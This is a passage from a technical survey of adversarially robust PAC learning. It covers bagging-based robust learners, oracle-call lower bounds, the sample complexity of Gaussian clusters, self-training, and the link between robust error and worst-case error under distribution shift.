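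For the agnostic case, Montasser keeps the 2019 boosting method but uses bagging as its inner learner. The excess over R* is of order √((d ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m). For m = 10,000, the extra factor ln² m is about 85, so this bound can require far more data than Hanneke and Shaeiri's.

### The price in RERM calls

Montasser's bagging algorithm is practical if RERM is. Each round picks a random t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. After on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) rounds, the algorithm takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. A random selection of order d* classifiers votes almost like the full collection at every input, as in the last step of the 2019 method.

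For d = 5, d* is at most 63, while the 2019 method makes on the order of m^5 calls. The rounds are also independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike in boosting, where each round depends on the previous one.

The factor d* now appears in the number of RERM calls instead of the number of examples, and in general it can't be removed. For every d, Montasser constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which d* − 1 calls are too few. With that many calls, the learner's robust error in the worst case exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has and whatever it does with the classifiers it receives. For d = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few. By contrast, without an adversary, a vote of three ERM classifiers reaches the optimal rate.

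The construction is easiest to follow for d = 1 and d* = 3. Suppose that the learner has made two calls and received f₁ and f₂. The class is built so that two inputs u and v exist with these outputs:

| Input | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | Every other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two classifiers gives u and v the same label, although the correct labels differ. Any other member of the class would distinguish u from v, but the learner has only these two. The class is so large that many members fit even a huge sample perfectly, and the learner's two calls almost never return the one that is correct everywhere. The adversary has a new pair like u and v at almost every test example. It uses u when the label is 1 and v when the label is 0, so a learner that cannot distinguish them is wrong about half the time. A third classifier would fix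 this, because each perturbation fools at most one member of this class, so a majority vote of any three distinct members is correct.

The lower bound applies to learners that can access H only through RERM. A learner that can inspect H directly might need fewer calls. For classes such as halfspaces, d* is close to d, so the dependence on d* adds little anyway.

### When an RERM call is feasible

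Montasser's theorem turns any efficient algorithm for RERM into an efficient robust learner in the realizable case, if d* is not too large. In the agnostic case, the learner also needs an efficient way to check whether a classifier is correct on every point in U(x). Whether RERM itself is efficient depends on H and U.

A halfspace outputs 1 when w·x + b > 0, where w is a list of n weights. If the adversary can change each coordinate by at most r, it can subtract at most r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from w·x. The halfspace therefore classifies every perturbation of an example with label 1 correctly exactly when w·x + b exceeds this amount, and a mirror-image condition holds for label 0. Halfspaces are a favourable case because linear programming can find weights that satisfy all these conditions, if such weights exist, in polynomial time.

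*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes an extension of this result to a broad range of other perturbation sets. It uses the ellipsoid method, which maintains a region known to contain suitable weights and tests the weights at its centre. A successful attack on those weights gives a condition they violate, which the method uses to cut away about half of the region. These results require that some halfspace has zero robust error. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even without an adversary.

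For other classes robust learning is intractable although ordinary learning is trivial. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2019, assuming only that some class is too hard to learn in polynomial time without an adversary. A construction of this kind hides the label in the input. Let c be a rule from the hard class. Write each bit of x three times, add c(x) as a final bit, and let the adversary flip any one bit. Three facts then give the result:

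1. Without the adversary, a classifier that copies the final bit is always right.
2. With the adversary, some classifier still has zero robust error. It recovers each bit of x by majority from its three copies, ignores the final bit and applies c.
3. Any classifier with low robust error must usually output c(x) whether the final bit is 0 or 1. Anyone could therefore use it to compute c(x) for a new x, by adding an arbitrary final bit. An efficient robust learner would thus be an efficient learner for the hard class, which by assumption doesn't exist.

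The obstacle here is computation rather than data. Each input of 3n + 1 bits has only 3n + 2 permitted versions, including the original, so even a single run of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) would generalize from a moderate sample. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out RERM for this class.

Neither result covers neural networks. Adversarial training approximates RERM, but step 5 of the leave-one-out proof requires classifiers that are right on *every* perturbation of their training examples, and adversarial training can't ensure that if its attack misses some perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce the gap between robust training error and robust test error.

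### Learning about the adversary from attacks

All these methods assume that the learner knows U, at least well enough to run RERM. Nobody can write U down when it is a set such as "images that look the same to a person". Montasser and colleagues therefore study learners that can access U only through a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong.

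The relevant measure is now the Littlestone dimension L, which comes from online learning. An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the correct one. L is the number of mistakes that the best online learner can be forced to make when some member of H fits all the labels. For 1,000 thresholds, L = 9, because a learner can always predict the label given by most of the remaining thresholds, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

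The simplest method goes through the training examples repeatedly and submits the current classifier to the oracle with each one. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, the method passes it and the original label to an online learner, then continues with the updated classifier. Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so the method needs at most L updates before it completes a pass with no successful attacks. In the realizable case, it needs about (L + ln(1/δ))/ε examples and at most about L oracle calls per example.

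A class is learnable in this way, for every U, exactly when L is finite, which is a much stronger requirement than finite d. Thresholds with arbitrary real cut-offs have d = 1 but infinite L. Suppose P contains only two inputs, 0 with label 1 and 1 with label 0. The adversary can move 0 anywhere below an unknown number s, and 1 to s or anywhere above it. Only the cut-off s has zero robust error. When the learner tries another cut-off, the oracle's answer can reveal only whether that cut-off was too low or too high, so a search over the real numbers may never end. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, the lower bound is about five oracle calls, even if the learner knows P completely.

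A more elaborate method needs a number of examples that depends only on d and d*, but its 2021 version made exponentially many oracle calls in both. Montasser notes that bagging reduces the number of calls to L times a polynomial in d and d*.

Real attacks sometimes miss perturbations that would succeed. If such an attack doesn't change, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error against future uses of it, but not against a different attack. If attackers change, a deployed classifier can keep learning. In the realizable case, if someone detects each successful attack and supplies the correct label, an online learner suffers at most L successful attacks in total, whoever the attackers are.

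Having access to U only at the training examples can also increase a learner's error. Montasser and colleagues show this in a 2022 paper using triples of points, in which one point is labelled 1, one is labelled 0, and the adversary can reach the third from only one of the other two. A learner with access to U everywhere can label each third point correctly without any data, by checking which of the other two points can be perturbed into it. A learner with access to U only at its training examples has to guess for every new triple, and for some U its average robust error is at least 1/6. Adversarial training and bagging both use U only at the training examples. The example doesn't contradict the bagging theorem, because its hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension.

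### Comparing against a stronger adversary

Before 2026, researchers had obtained sample sizes linear in d by relaxing the goal. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) requires the learner's robust error under perturbations in U(x) to be at most ε above the lowest robust error in H under a larger set V(x). Typically U(x) is a ball of radius r around x, and V(x) is a ball of radius (1 + γ)r. With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the learner's classifier has to withstand changes of size up to 1, and its error is compared with that of the best classifier in H for changes of size up to 1.1.

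*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a method for the case where some member of H has zero robust error under V. The method runs RERM once, with V as the perturbation set, to get a classifier h. At a test input z, it outputs the label that h gives to most of the ball of radius γr around z.

This smoothing removes isolated mistakes. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z in U(x), then h must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside V(x) and, in n dimensions, makes up a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of V(x)'s volume. So h is wrong on at least half that fraction of V(x), and a finite grid of test points inside V(x), chosen in advance and used only in the proof, is enough to detect this. The problem then has finite perturbation sets, for which a single RERM generalizes.

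The required sample size is about d(ln d + n ln(1 + 1/γ))/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. For a colour image with n = 3,072 values and γ = 0.1, the term n ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400, so the bound is thousands of times the classical one. Bagging now needs only on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable case, without tolerance. The tolerant method still has the advantages that it calls RERM once instead of about d* times and outputs a slightly blurred member of H rather than a vote.

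The blurring is necessary. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for any amount of tolerance there is a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls. The hidden-mistake construction shows why, since its points can be moved further apart to make room for the larger balls while the mistakes stay inside the smaller ones. A proper learner can succeed if the class rules out isolated mistakes. One such condition, from *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022), is that whenever a classifier is wrong at a permitted perturbation, it is also wrong throughout a small neighbourhood of perturbations in the larger set.

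### What the optimal rates leave undetermined

As with the dictator rules, an agnostic guarantee is of little use if the best robust error in H is high. More data reduces only ε, and lowering that error requires a different class or a weaker adversary.

The proof also needs test examples drawn from P, because otherwise a removed training example can't stand in for a test example. If the test examples come from Q, a low leave-one-out count gives no guarantee about the error on them, unless every test input lies in the perturbation set of a suitable draw from P.

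The rates are also for the worst case over U, and some adversaries make learning much easier. In one example by Montasser and colleagues, H contains halfspaces over infinitely many features, and the adversary can arbitrarily change all but k of the features. H has infinite VC dimension, but a learner that ignores the corruptible features needs only on the order of k examples to reach a fixed accuracy.

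Their 2022 paper gives a dimension that determines the realizable sample size for each pair of H and U, up to logarithmic factors. It uses a graph whose vertices are the datasets of n examples that some member of H classifies robustly. An edge connects two datasets if they differ in a single example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both into the same input z. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and must label z can be right for only one of the two datasets. Its labels therefore give each edge a direction, towards the dataset for which the label is correct. The dimension is the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the edges leaves a dataset with at least n/3 leave-one-out mistakes.

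Montasser proved in 2026 that this dimension is at most of order d, confirming a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Another conjecture from that paper, which Hanneke and Shaeiri list as open, concerns a simpler quantity. This is the largest n for which some finite collection of datasets, each with n examples, has a conflict within the collection at every example in every dataset. With no adversary, it equals d. If the conjecture is true, this quantity determines how the sample size grows for every fixed U, without having to consider all the ways of resolving the conflicts.

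The rates are worst cases over the distribution P. The hardest distribution for robust learning requires about as much data as the hardest one for ordinary learning, but on a particular distribution, such as two Gaussian clusters, robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

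## Two Gaussian clusters, where robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on a simple problem in which each class is a round cloud of points. A single labelled example is enough for low ordinary error, but low robust error requires a number of examples that grows as the square root of the input dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. This requirement applies to every learner, proper or improper, including majority votes. The result and the 2026 theorems, in which robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data, are both true, although they look incompatible.

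### The model and the averaging classifier

In this section, d is the number of input dimensions. The classifiers are halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, so their VC dimension is also d.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The clusters are centred at θ and −θ, which the learner is not given. The length of θ is about √d, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. The adversary can change every coordinate by at most r.

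The averaging classifier multiplies each of the m training inputs by its label, takes the mean w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. Multiplying by the labels puts the two clouds on top of each other, so w equals θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√m per coordinate. Let a be the cosine of the angle between w and θ, which is close to 1/√(1 + σ²/m). Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, derive formulas for both errors, which in this notation are

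ordinary error = Φ(−a√d/σ), robust error = Φ(−(a − br)√d/σ).

Here Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. The worst perturbation moves every coordinate by r against the sign of the corresponding weight, which gives the term br. The factor b is at most 1 and is about 0.8 when the weights look like Gaussian draws.

With one example, a is about 1/σ, so the ordinary error is about Φ(−√d/σ²), which is low as long as σ² is a small enough fraction of √d. The direction w is then nearly perpendicular to θ, but the classifier compensates by adding up weak evidence from d coordinates. Robustness requires a to exceed 0.8r, and this threshold doesn't fall as d grows. Since a² is about m/(m + σ²), m has to be of order r²σ². The √d therefore comes from the noise level. Schmidt and colleagues let σ² grow in proportion to √d, the fastest growth at which one example still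 gives low ordinary error. If σ stayed fixed as d grew, the gap would not widen.

For a numerical instance, take d = 1,000,000, as in a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and draw the coordinates of θ from a standard normal distribution. Let σ = 20 and r = 0.5, so that the adversary's change to a pixel is a fortieth of the noise already there. The formulas give:

| Training examples | Cosine a | Ordinary error | Robust error |
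|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.16 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.33 | almost 0 | 99.9% |
| 80 | 0.41 | almost 0 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.45 | almost 0 | 0.8% |

A robust classifier exists all along, because w = θ has robust error Φ(−30). The learner just can't find it from a few examples.

### Why every learner needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove that if m is below a constant times r²√d/ln d, the expected robust error of any learner is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that ignores its input does about as well. Their argument treats θ as a random draw, with standard normal coordinates:

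1. After m examples, the best estimate of θ is the average w multiplied by m/(m + σ²). Call it t. The remainder θ − t is Gaussian, and the sample contains no information about it.
2. The adversary subtracts t from every input with label +1 and adds t to every input with label −1.
3. Given the sample, the perturbed inputs of both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero. Any classifier is therefore wrong half the time on average.
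4. This attack is permitted if no coordinate of t is larger than r. The coordinates have standard deviation √(m/(m + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works until m reaches roughly r²σ²/(2 ln d).

In the numerical instance with three examples, the coordinates of t have standard deviation 0.086, and the largest of the million is typically about 0.43, within the limit of 0.5. So every learner has an expected robust error of at least 49%. The bound doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds with fewer than the 100 examples that averaging needs. The logarithmic factor accounts for most of the gap between three and 100.

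This adversary makes the same change to every input of a class, whatever the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also covers a distribution shift in which the centres move by at most r per coordinate and nobody perturbs individual inputs. In the instance, the shifted centres are only 0.4% closer together than the originals. A classifier built from the shifted centres would make almost no mistakes, but one trained on three examples from P does no better than guessing.

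### How both results can be true

The bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri give a number of examples that is enough for every distribution. With d = 1,000,000 and a target error of ε = 0.01, the realizable rate of d/ε comes to 100 million examples, ignoring constants. The two clouds overlap slightly, so no halfspace has exactly zero robust error. But the best robust error is so close to zero that Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound gives practically the same rate.

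For some distributions, ordinary learning really does need that many examples. The same distributions are as hard with this adversary if their points are so far apart that a change of r makes no difference. This gives four sample sizes:

| | Ordinary error of 1% | Robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution for halfspaces | about 100 million | about 100 million |
| Two Gaussian clusters | 1 | about 100 |

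The 2026 theorems apply to the first row, and Schmidt and colleagues' result applies to the second, where robust learning needs 100 times as many samples as ordinary learning. Both kinds of learning are far easier on the clusters than in the worst case, but the clusters' simple shape helps ordinary learning much more. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the need for extra data that Schmidt and colleagues found as specific to the distribution.

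The comparison on one distribution is often more relevant to someone with a fixed dataset. Ordinary test error may be low because the problem is easy, in which case it is weak evidence that the sample is large enough for robustness.

### A similar distribution where the gap disappears

Schmidt and colleagues also study data in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Each class has a template, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's template with probability slightly above 1/2. As with the clusters, one example can give low ordinary error. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand perturbations about as large as they can tolerate. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for low robust error too.

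The images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to a network for MNIST, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, thresholding made no significant difference. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did, which is consistent with the Gaussian model.

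### Unlabelled data can close the gap

In the Gaussian model, a learner with one example already labels most inputs correctly. What it lacks is a precise estimate of θ, and unlabelled inputs contain information about θ too. Carmon and colleagues use this in a procedure called self-training:

1. Average the labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Let it label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Average those inputs with their new labels to get the final classifier.

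Wrong labels do limited harm if the first classifier is right more often than wrong. The mistakes mainly shorten the final average without turning it away from θ, and the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In the numerical example, one labelled example and about 100 unlabelled ones work about as well as 100 labelled examples.

In Carmon and colleagues' general theorem, n₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most 1/3. Without unlabelled data, 4r²√(d/n₀) times n₀ labelled examples bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%. Self-training achieves this with n₀ labelled examples and 288r²√(d/n₀) times n₀ unlabelled ones. The proven bound for self-training therefore requires 72 times as many inputs but far fewer labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, a parallel 2019 paper, finds that unlabelled data match labelled data up to constant factors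 in a simple statistical setting. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

These results assume that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two clouds and that each cloud corresponds to one class. Carmon and colleagues also analyse a mixture in which only a fraction of the unlabelled inputs is relevant and the rest is noise. If half is relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise, and so four times as many inputs in total.

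In their experiments, Carmon and colleagues chose extra data to resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used a classifier to select 500,000 images from the large collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per pixel rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best earlier model trained with the same robust loss. On SVHN, with changes of at most 4/255, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels it was 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images. They leave open whether enough unlabelled data would close every gap of this kind.

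### Newer theories of adversarial training

Two papers from 2026 analyse adversarial training under other assumptions about the data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses learned weights, called attention, to set how much each patch counts. Benign overfitting means that a network fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new data.

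In their data model, one patch of each image is a fixed signal vector that depends only on the label. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular and equally long. All other patches are Gaussian noise, perpendicular to both signals. The adversary can move each patch by a distance of at most r. The result depends on how r compares with the signal's length s:

- If r is below about s divided by the logarithm of the network's hidden dimension, attention learns much as it does without an adversary. Robust training loss and robust test error are both close to zero if the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is above a constant.
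- If r is larger but still below a constant fraction of s, attention stays nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear classifier. It can still succeed, but the proof requires a stronger signal or more data.
- If r is at least s, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

The adversary can win somewhat earlier, with a budget of 0.71s, because the midpoint between the two signals is that far from each and moving both there makes the classes identical. The theorem also assumes a very high input dimension, a suitable random starting point and small training steps. Experiments on synthetic data and real images gave the predicted boundary between success and failure, but Zhang and colleagues had rescaled the real images and added Gaussian noise, which made them more like the theoretical model.

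Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, make weaker assumptions about the shape of the data. They study the lowest average loss under attack that any classifier can achieve on the training sample, with no restriction to a hypothesis class. Their first central limit theorem shows that, for large m, the distribution of this loss across samples is approximately Gaussian around its mean, with a spread proportional to 1/√m. The mean may differ from the true value for P, and the theorem does not describe this bias. A second theorem is centred on the true value, but it applies to a problem in which random noise has been added to the data.

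For two classes, the first theorem holds if each class has a probability density on a connected region and the best attack doesn't merge all the data of the two classes. The adversary's penalty for moving a point must also rise smoothly with distance, as the squared distance does, which excludes the perturbation sets used so far. With a fixed limit on perturbations, a small change in the data can make the loss jump. Suppose three equally likely classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary's changes to the two coordinates can add up to at most 1. It can move all three classes to the origin, so even the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point moves to (−1.01, 0), the adversary can merge only the other two, and the error drops to one third.

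Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the learned classifier is than the best possible one. With m training examples and d ≥ 3 input dimensions, the bound shrinks like m^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for d = 10. The bound is useless for images, which have far more dimensions. It improves if the data lie close to a set of much lower dimension, but that is again an assumption about the distribution.

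### What has to stay the same

One way to apply such a theorem to another distribution is to train a new classifier on new data. If the new data are again two round Gaussian clouds with the same noise level, the sample sizes are the same wherever the centres are. If the coordinates are +1 or −1 instead, the need for √d examples disappears. Schmidt and colleagues add that their lower bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than in the model, or if the learner has prior knowledge about θ, for instance through the design of the network.

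The other is to keep the trained classifier and change the test distribution. Take the classifier trained on 100 examples in the numerical instance, with an ordinary error of almost 0 and a robust error of 0.8%:

| Change from P to Q | Ordinary error under Q | Robust error under Q |
|---|---|---|
| The noise doubles to σ = 40 | almost 0 | 11% |
| The centres become ±θ′, with θ′ unrelated to θ | about 50% | almost 100% |

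Both test distributions are still pairs of Gaussian clouds, so the formulas can predict these errors. But the classifier also depends on the particular θ it learned, which is useless in the second case.

A third change moves each centre by up to 0.5 per coordinate. The ordinary error under Q is then at most 0.8%, because the adversary could have made the same change to every input. This argument doesn't depend on the clusters being Gaussian.

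## Robust error as worst-case error over nearby distributions

The argument for the moved cluster centres works for every P. If the test distribution Q differs from P only by changes that the adversary could have made, a classifier's error on Q is at most its robust error on P. The bound is exact, because some change of this kind raises the ordinary error to the robust error. Robust error is therefore the worst ordinary error over a set of distributions near P, and a robust PAC bound is also a guarantee about shifts to those distributions. Pydi and Jog proved this equivalence in 2019 and worked out the conditions for it in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022).

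### The proof in both directions

Let the adversary move any input by a distance of at most r, and write R_r(h) for the resulting robust error of h. For images, the distance can be the largest difference in any pixel. Now suppose we can draw an example (x, y) from P and an example (z, y) from Q as a pair, with the same label, so that z is within r of x with probability 1. Each half of the pair must still follow its own distribution. The smallest r for which such a pairing exists is the infinity-Wasserstein distance between P and Q, here with labels unchanged. The claim is that

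R_r(h) = the largest err_Q(h) over all Q within distance r of P.

No such Q gives a larger error. If h mislabels z in a drawn pair, then h makes a robust mistake on (x, y), because z is within r of x and has the same label, so the adversary could have replaced x with z. Every mistake under Q therefore comes with a robust mistake under P, so err_Q(h) ≤ R_r(h).

We can construct a Q that reaches R_r(h) from h itself. Whenever h makes a robust mistake on (x, y), we move x to a point within r of x that h mislabels, and keep the label y. We leave all other inputs where they are. The resulting Q is within r of P, and h now makes an ordinary mistake wherever it made a robust one, so err_Q(h) = R_r(h).

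Three technical conditions make this argument rigorous:

- The pairing must exist at exactly r. The definition of the distance only supplies pairings with moves of at most r + 1/n, for every n. If the input space is complete and separable, as ordinary n-dimensional space is, some of these pairings converge to one with moves of at most r.
- The set of examples with robust mistakes must have a probability. This can fail under the usual definition of a measurable set, the Borel sets. Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in three dimensions for which the set of points within r of it is not Borel. The problem disappears if every subset of a zero-probability set also counts as measurable.
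- The choice of a mislabelled point for each x must be a measurable function, or Q would not be a distribution. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that such a choice exists.

Ordinary neural networks satisfy these conditions.

The requirement that labels stay unchanged matters more in practice. The earlier threshold example has evenly spread inputs, a true cut-off of 0.60 and r = 0.02. The rule with cut-off 0.61 then has a robust error of 0.04. If inputs that cross the true boundary take their new correct label, the rule's error can reach 0.05, which is above the robust error, so the theorem doesn't cover such shifts.

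### What a robust PAC bound now guarantees

If a learned classifier's robust error on P is at most ε, its ordinary error is at most ε on every Q within distance r. The guarantee holds for all of these distributions with the same training set, even if someone picks Q after seeing the classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bounds show that the classical sample sizes are enough for this, up to constant factors. In the agnostic case, the error on each Q is at most ε above the lowest robust error in H, but another classifier in H may still do much better on a particular Q.

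Pydi and Jog proved that a fixed Q can be as bad as the worst Q in the proof, which depends on the classifier. If the learner may use any classifier, some Q within r of P gives every classifier an error at least as high as the best robust error on P. The guarantee is therefore not necessarily too pessimistic for a shift that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a new scanner. Their theorem applies to n-dimensional space and to other spaces with suitable midpoints between points.

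In the threshold example, we get this Q by moving the inputs between 0.56 and 0.60 up by 0.02 and those between 0.60 and 0.64 down by 0.02. Both groups land between 0.58 and 0.62, where the two labels are equally likely at every location. These inputs make up 8% of the total, so every classifier has an error of at least 4% on Q, even one designed for it. The true rule's robust error on P is also 4%.

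### Allowing exceptions and a second adversary

Real shifts rarely keep every input within r. Suppose that z is a permitted perturbation of x, with the same label, in all but a fraction η of pairs. If h mislabels z, then either the pair is an exception or h makes a robust mistake on (x, y). Hence

err_Q(h) ≤ R_r(h) + η.

If a classifier has a robust error of 3%, and 2% of test images are upside down while the rest stay within the allowed perturbations, its test error is at most 5%. The images outside the allowed perturbations can lie anywhere and have any labels. The argument also works for perturbation sets that are not balls.

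*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of shift for a method that outputs a set of plausible labels. It proves that every such shift amounts to moving each point by at most r, then replacing at most a fraction η of the distribution with anything else.

The pairing has to match test inputs with inputs from P in the proportions that P produces them. It isn't enough for most test inputs to lie close to *some* input that P can produce. A test set made up of copies of one rare training image would meet that weaker condition, and the classifier could be wrong on every copy.

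A second extension covers an attack on data that have already shifted. Suppose that Q is within r of P, and an adversary then moves each input from Q by up to s. The attacked input is within s of z, which is within r of x, so by the triangle inequality it is within r + s of x. The robust error on Q at radius s is therefore at most the robust error on P at radius r + s. If a network has low robust error at 8/255 per pixel and a new camera changes pixels by up to 3/255, the same error bound holds for attacks of up to 5/255 on the new camera's images.

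### Four changes to a set of medical scans

Take a classifier of medical scans whose robust error is 1% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

A new scanner makes every pixel 5/255 brighter. Each scan is within 8/255 of the one the old scanner would have produced, and the diagnosis is the same, so the error is at most 1%. If the new scanner added 20/255 instead, the guarantee would not apply.

Patients now lie at a slight angle, so the scans are rotated by a few degrees. Where white bone meets a black background, some pixels switch from black to white, a change of 255/255. The guarantee does not cover this rotation, although a radiologist might hardly notice it. U(x) could contain rotations of x instead of small pixel changes, but that requires separate results on known families of transformations.

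The equivalence also doesn't cover a change in how doctors define the disease, because moving the inputs can't change a label. If the new definition changes the diagnosis of 3% of patients, the bound with exceptions gives an error of at most 4%. If it reversed every diagnosis, the error would be at least 99%.

Patients over 80 grow from 5% of the total to 50%, while the scans and diagnoses within each age group stay the same. Turning P into Q by moving inputs would require changing many scans of younger patients into scans of older ones, which generally takes far more than 8/255 per pixel. If we treat the extra patients as exceptions instead, η = 0.45, and the resulting error bound of 46% is of little use.

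A different argument gives a much better bound here. Let w(x, y) be the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an example is under Q than under P. It is 0.50/0.05 = 10 for patients over 80 and 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for everyone else. The error under Q is the average under P of w over the examples that h gets wrong, counting zero for the rest. If w is never above W, then

err_Q(h) ≤ W × err_P(h).

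An ordinary error of 1% can therefore rise to at most 10%. It reaches 10% if all the mistakes are on patients over 80, because the classifier then errs on 20% of that group. If the mistakes are spread evenly across ages, the error stays at 1%.

The same bound applies to changed label frequencies. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients from 1% to 20%, W is 20. A classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error of 1% before the outbreak and 20% during it, which equals the bound.

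This argument doesn't use robustness, so an ordinary PAC guarantee is enough. To guarantee an error of at most 1% after the change in age groups, the learner needs an error of at most 0.1% before it, which takes about ten times as much data in the realizable case. The ratio bound also applies to robust mistakes, so if the age groups change and the scans also become slightly brighter, the error is at most ten times the robust error. If a group is absent from P, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

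### Guarding against many reweightings

The density-ratio bound is useful when W has a known limit. Distributionally robust optimization works with less specific knowledge by choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions. RERM is an example where the set contains every distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance r of the training sample.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study sets of reweightings. Q can make examples more or less likely, subject to the limit

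(E_P[w^k] − 1) / (k(k − 1)) ≤ ρ,

where k > 1 sets how heavily large ratios count. For k = 2, the left side is half the variance of w.

The worst error over this set depends only on the ordinary error p. Averaging w over the mistakes, and separately over the correct examples, leaves the error under Q unchanged and can't increase the left side of the limit. The worst reweighting can therefore multiply the probability of every mistake by the same factor. For k = 2, the worst error is

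p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

until p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ), from where on it is 1.

The growth of the older group from 5% to 50% corresponds to ρ = 2.13. The formula protects against every reweighting with the same ρ, including ones that concentrate on much rarer examples:

| Ordinary error | Worst error if w ≤ 10 | Worst error if ρ = 2.13, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6.6% |
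| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

For small errors, the last column shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the ordinary error, so a worst-case error of 5% requires an ordinary error of about 0.06%. In the realizable case, reaching that takes nearly 90 times as much data as reaching an ordinary error of 5%. If w is limited to 10, reaching a worst-case error of 5% takes only ten times as much.

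For small ε and δ, Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that the required sample size in the realizable case is of order

max(1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k/(k−1))) × (d + ln(1/δ)).

Here d is again the VC dimension. With ρ fixed, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 1.5. It approaches the ordinary value of 1 as k grows, because a large k heavily penalizes extreme ratios. In the agnostic case, the exponent is the larger of 2 and k/(k − 1), up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 2, the dependence on ε therefore matches that of ordinary agnostic learning, although the sample size still grows with ρ. The best earlier upper bound for k = 2 grew as 1/ε⁴.

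The worst error never decreases as the ordinary error rises, so ERM also minimizes the worst error on the training sample. The learner needs more data but no new algorithm, and a proper learner loses at most a logarithmic factor. Guarding against movement, by contrast, requires RERM, and for some classes no proper learner succeeds.

Reweighting P cannot produce an input that has zero probability under P. In the example of eight classifiers with hidden mistakes, the classifier 100 is right at 0, 10 and 20, so its error stays at zero however we reweight these three points, but moving the input from 0 to 0.1 exposes its mistake.

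The case k → 1, where the limit becomes one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is still open. Reweighting can then increase the share of rare mistakes much more. The change in age groups has a divergence of 0.83, and the ordinary error would have to be about one in a billion to keep the worst-case error within that limit at 5%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suggest that the sample size may no longer be polynomial in 1/ε in this case.

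### Limiting the average move

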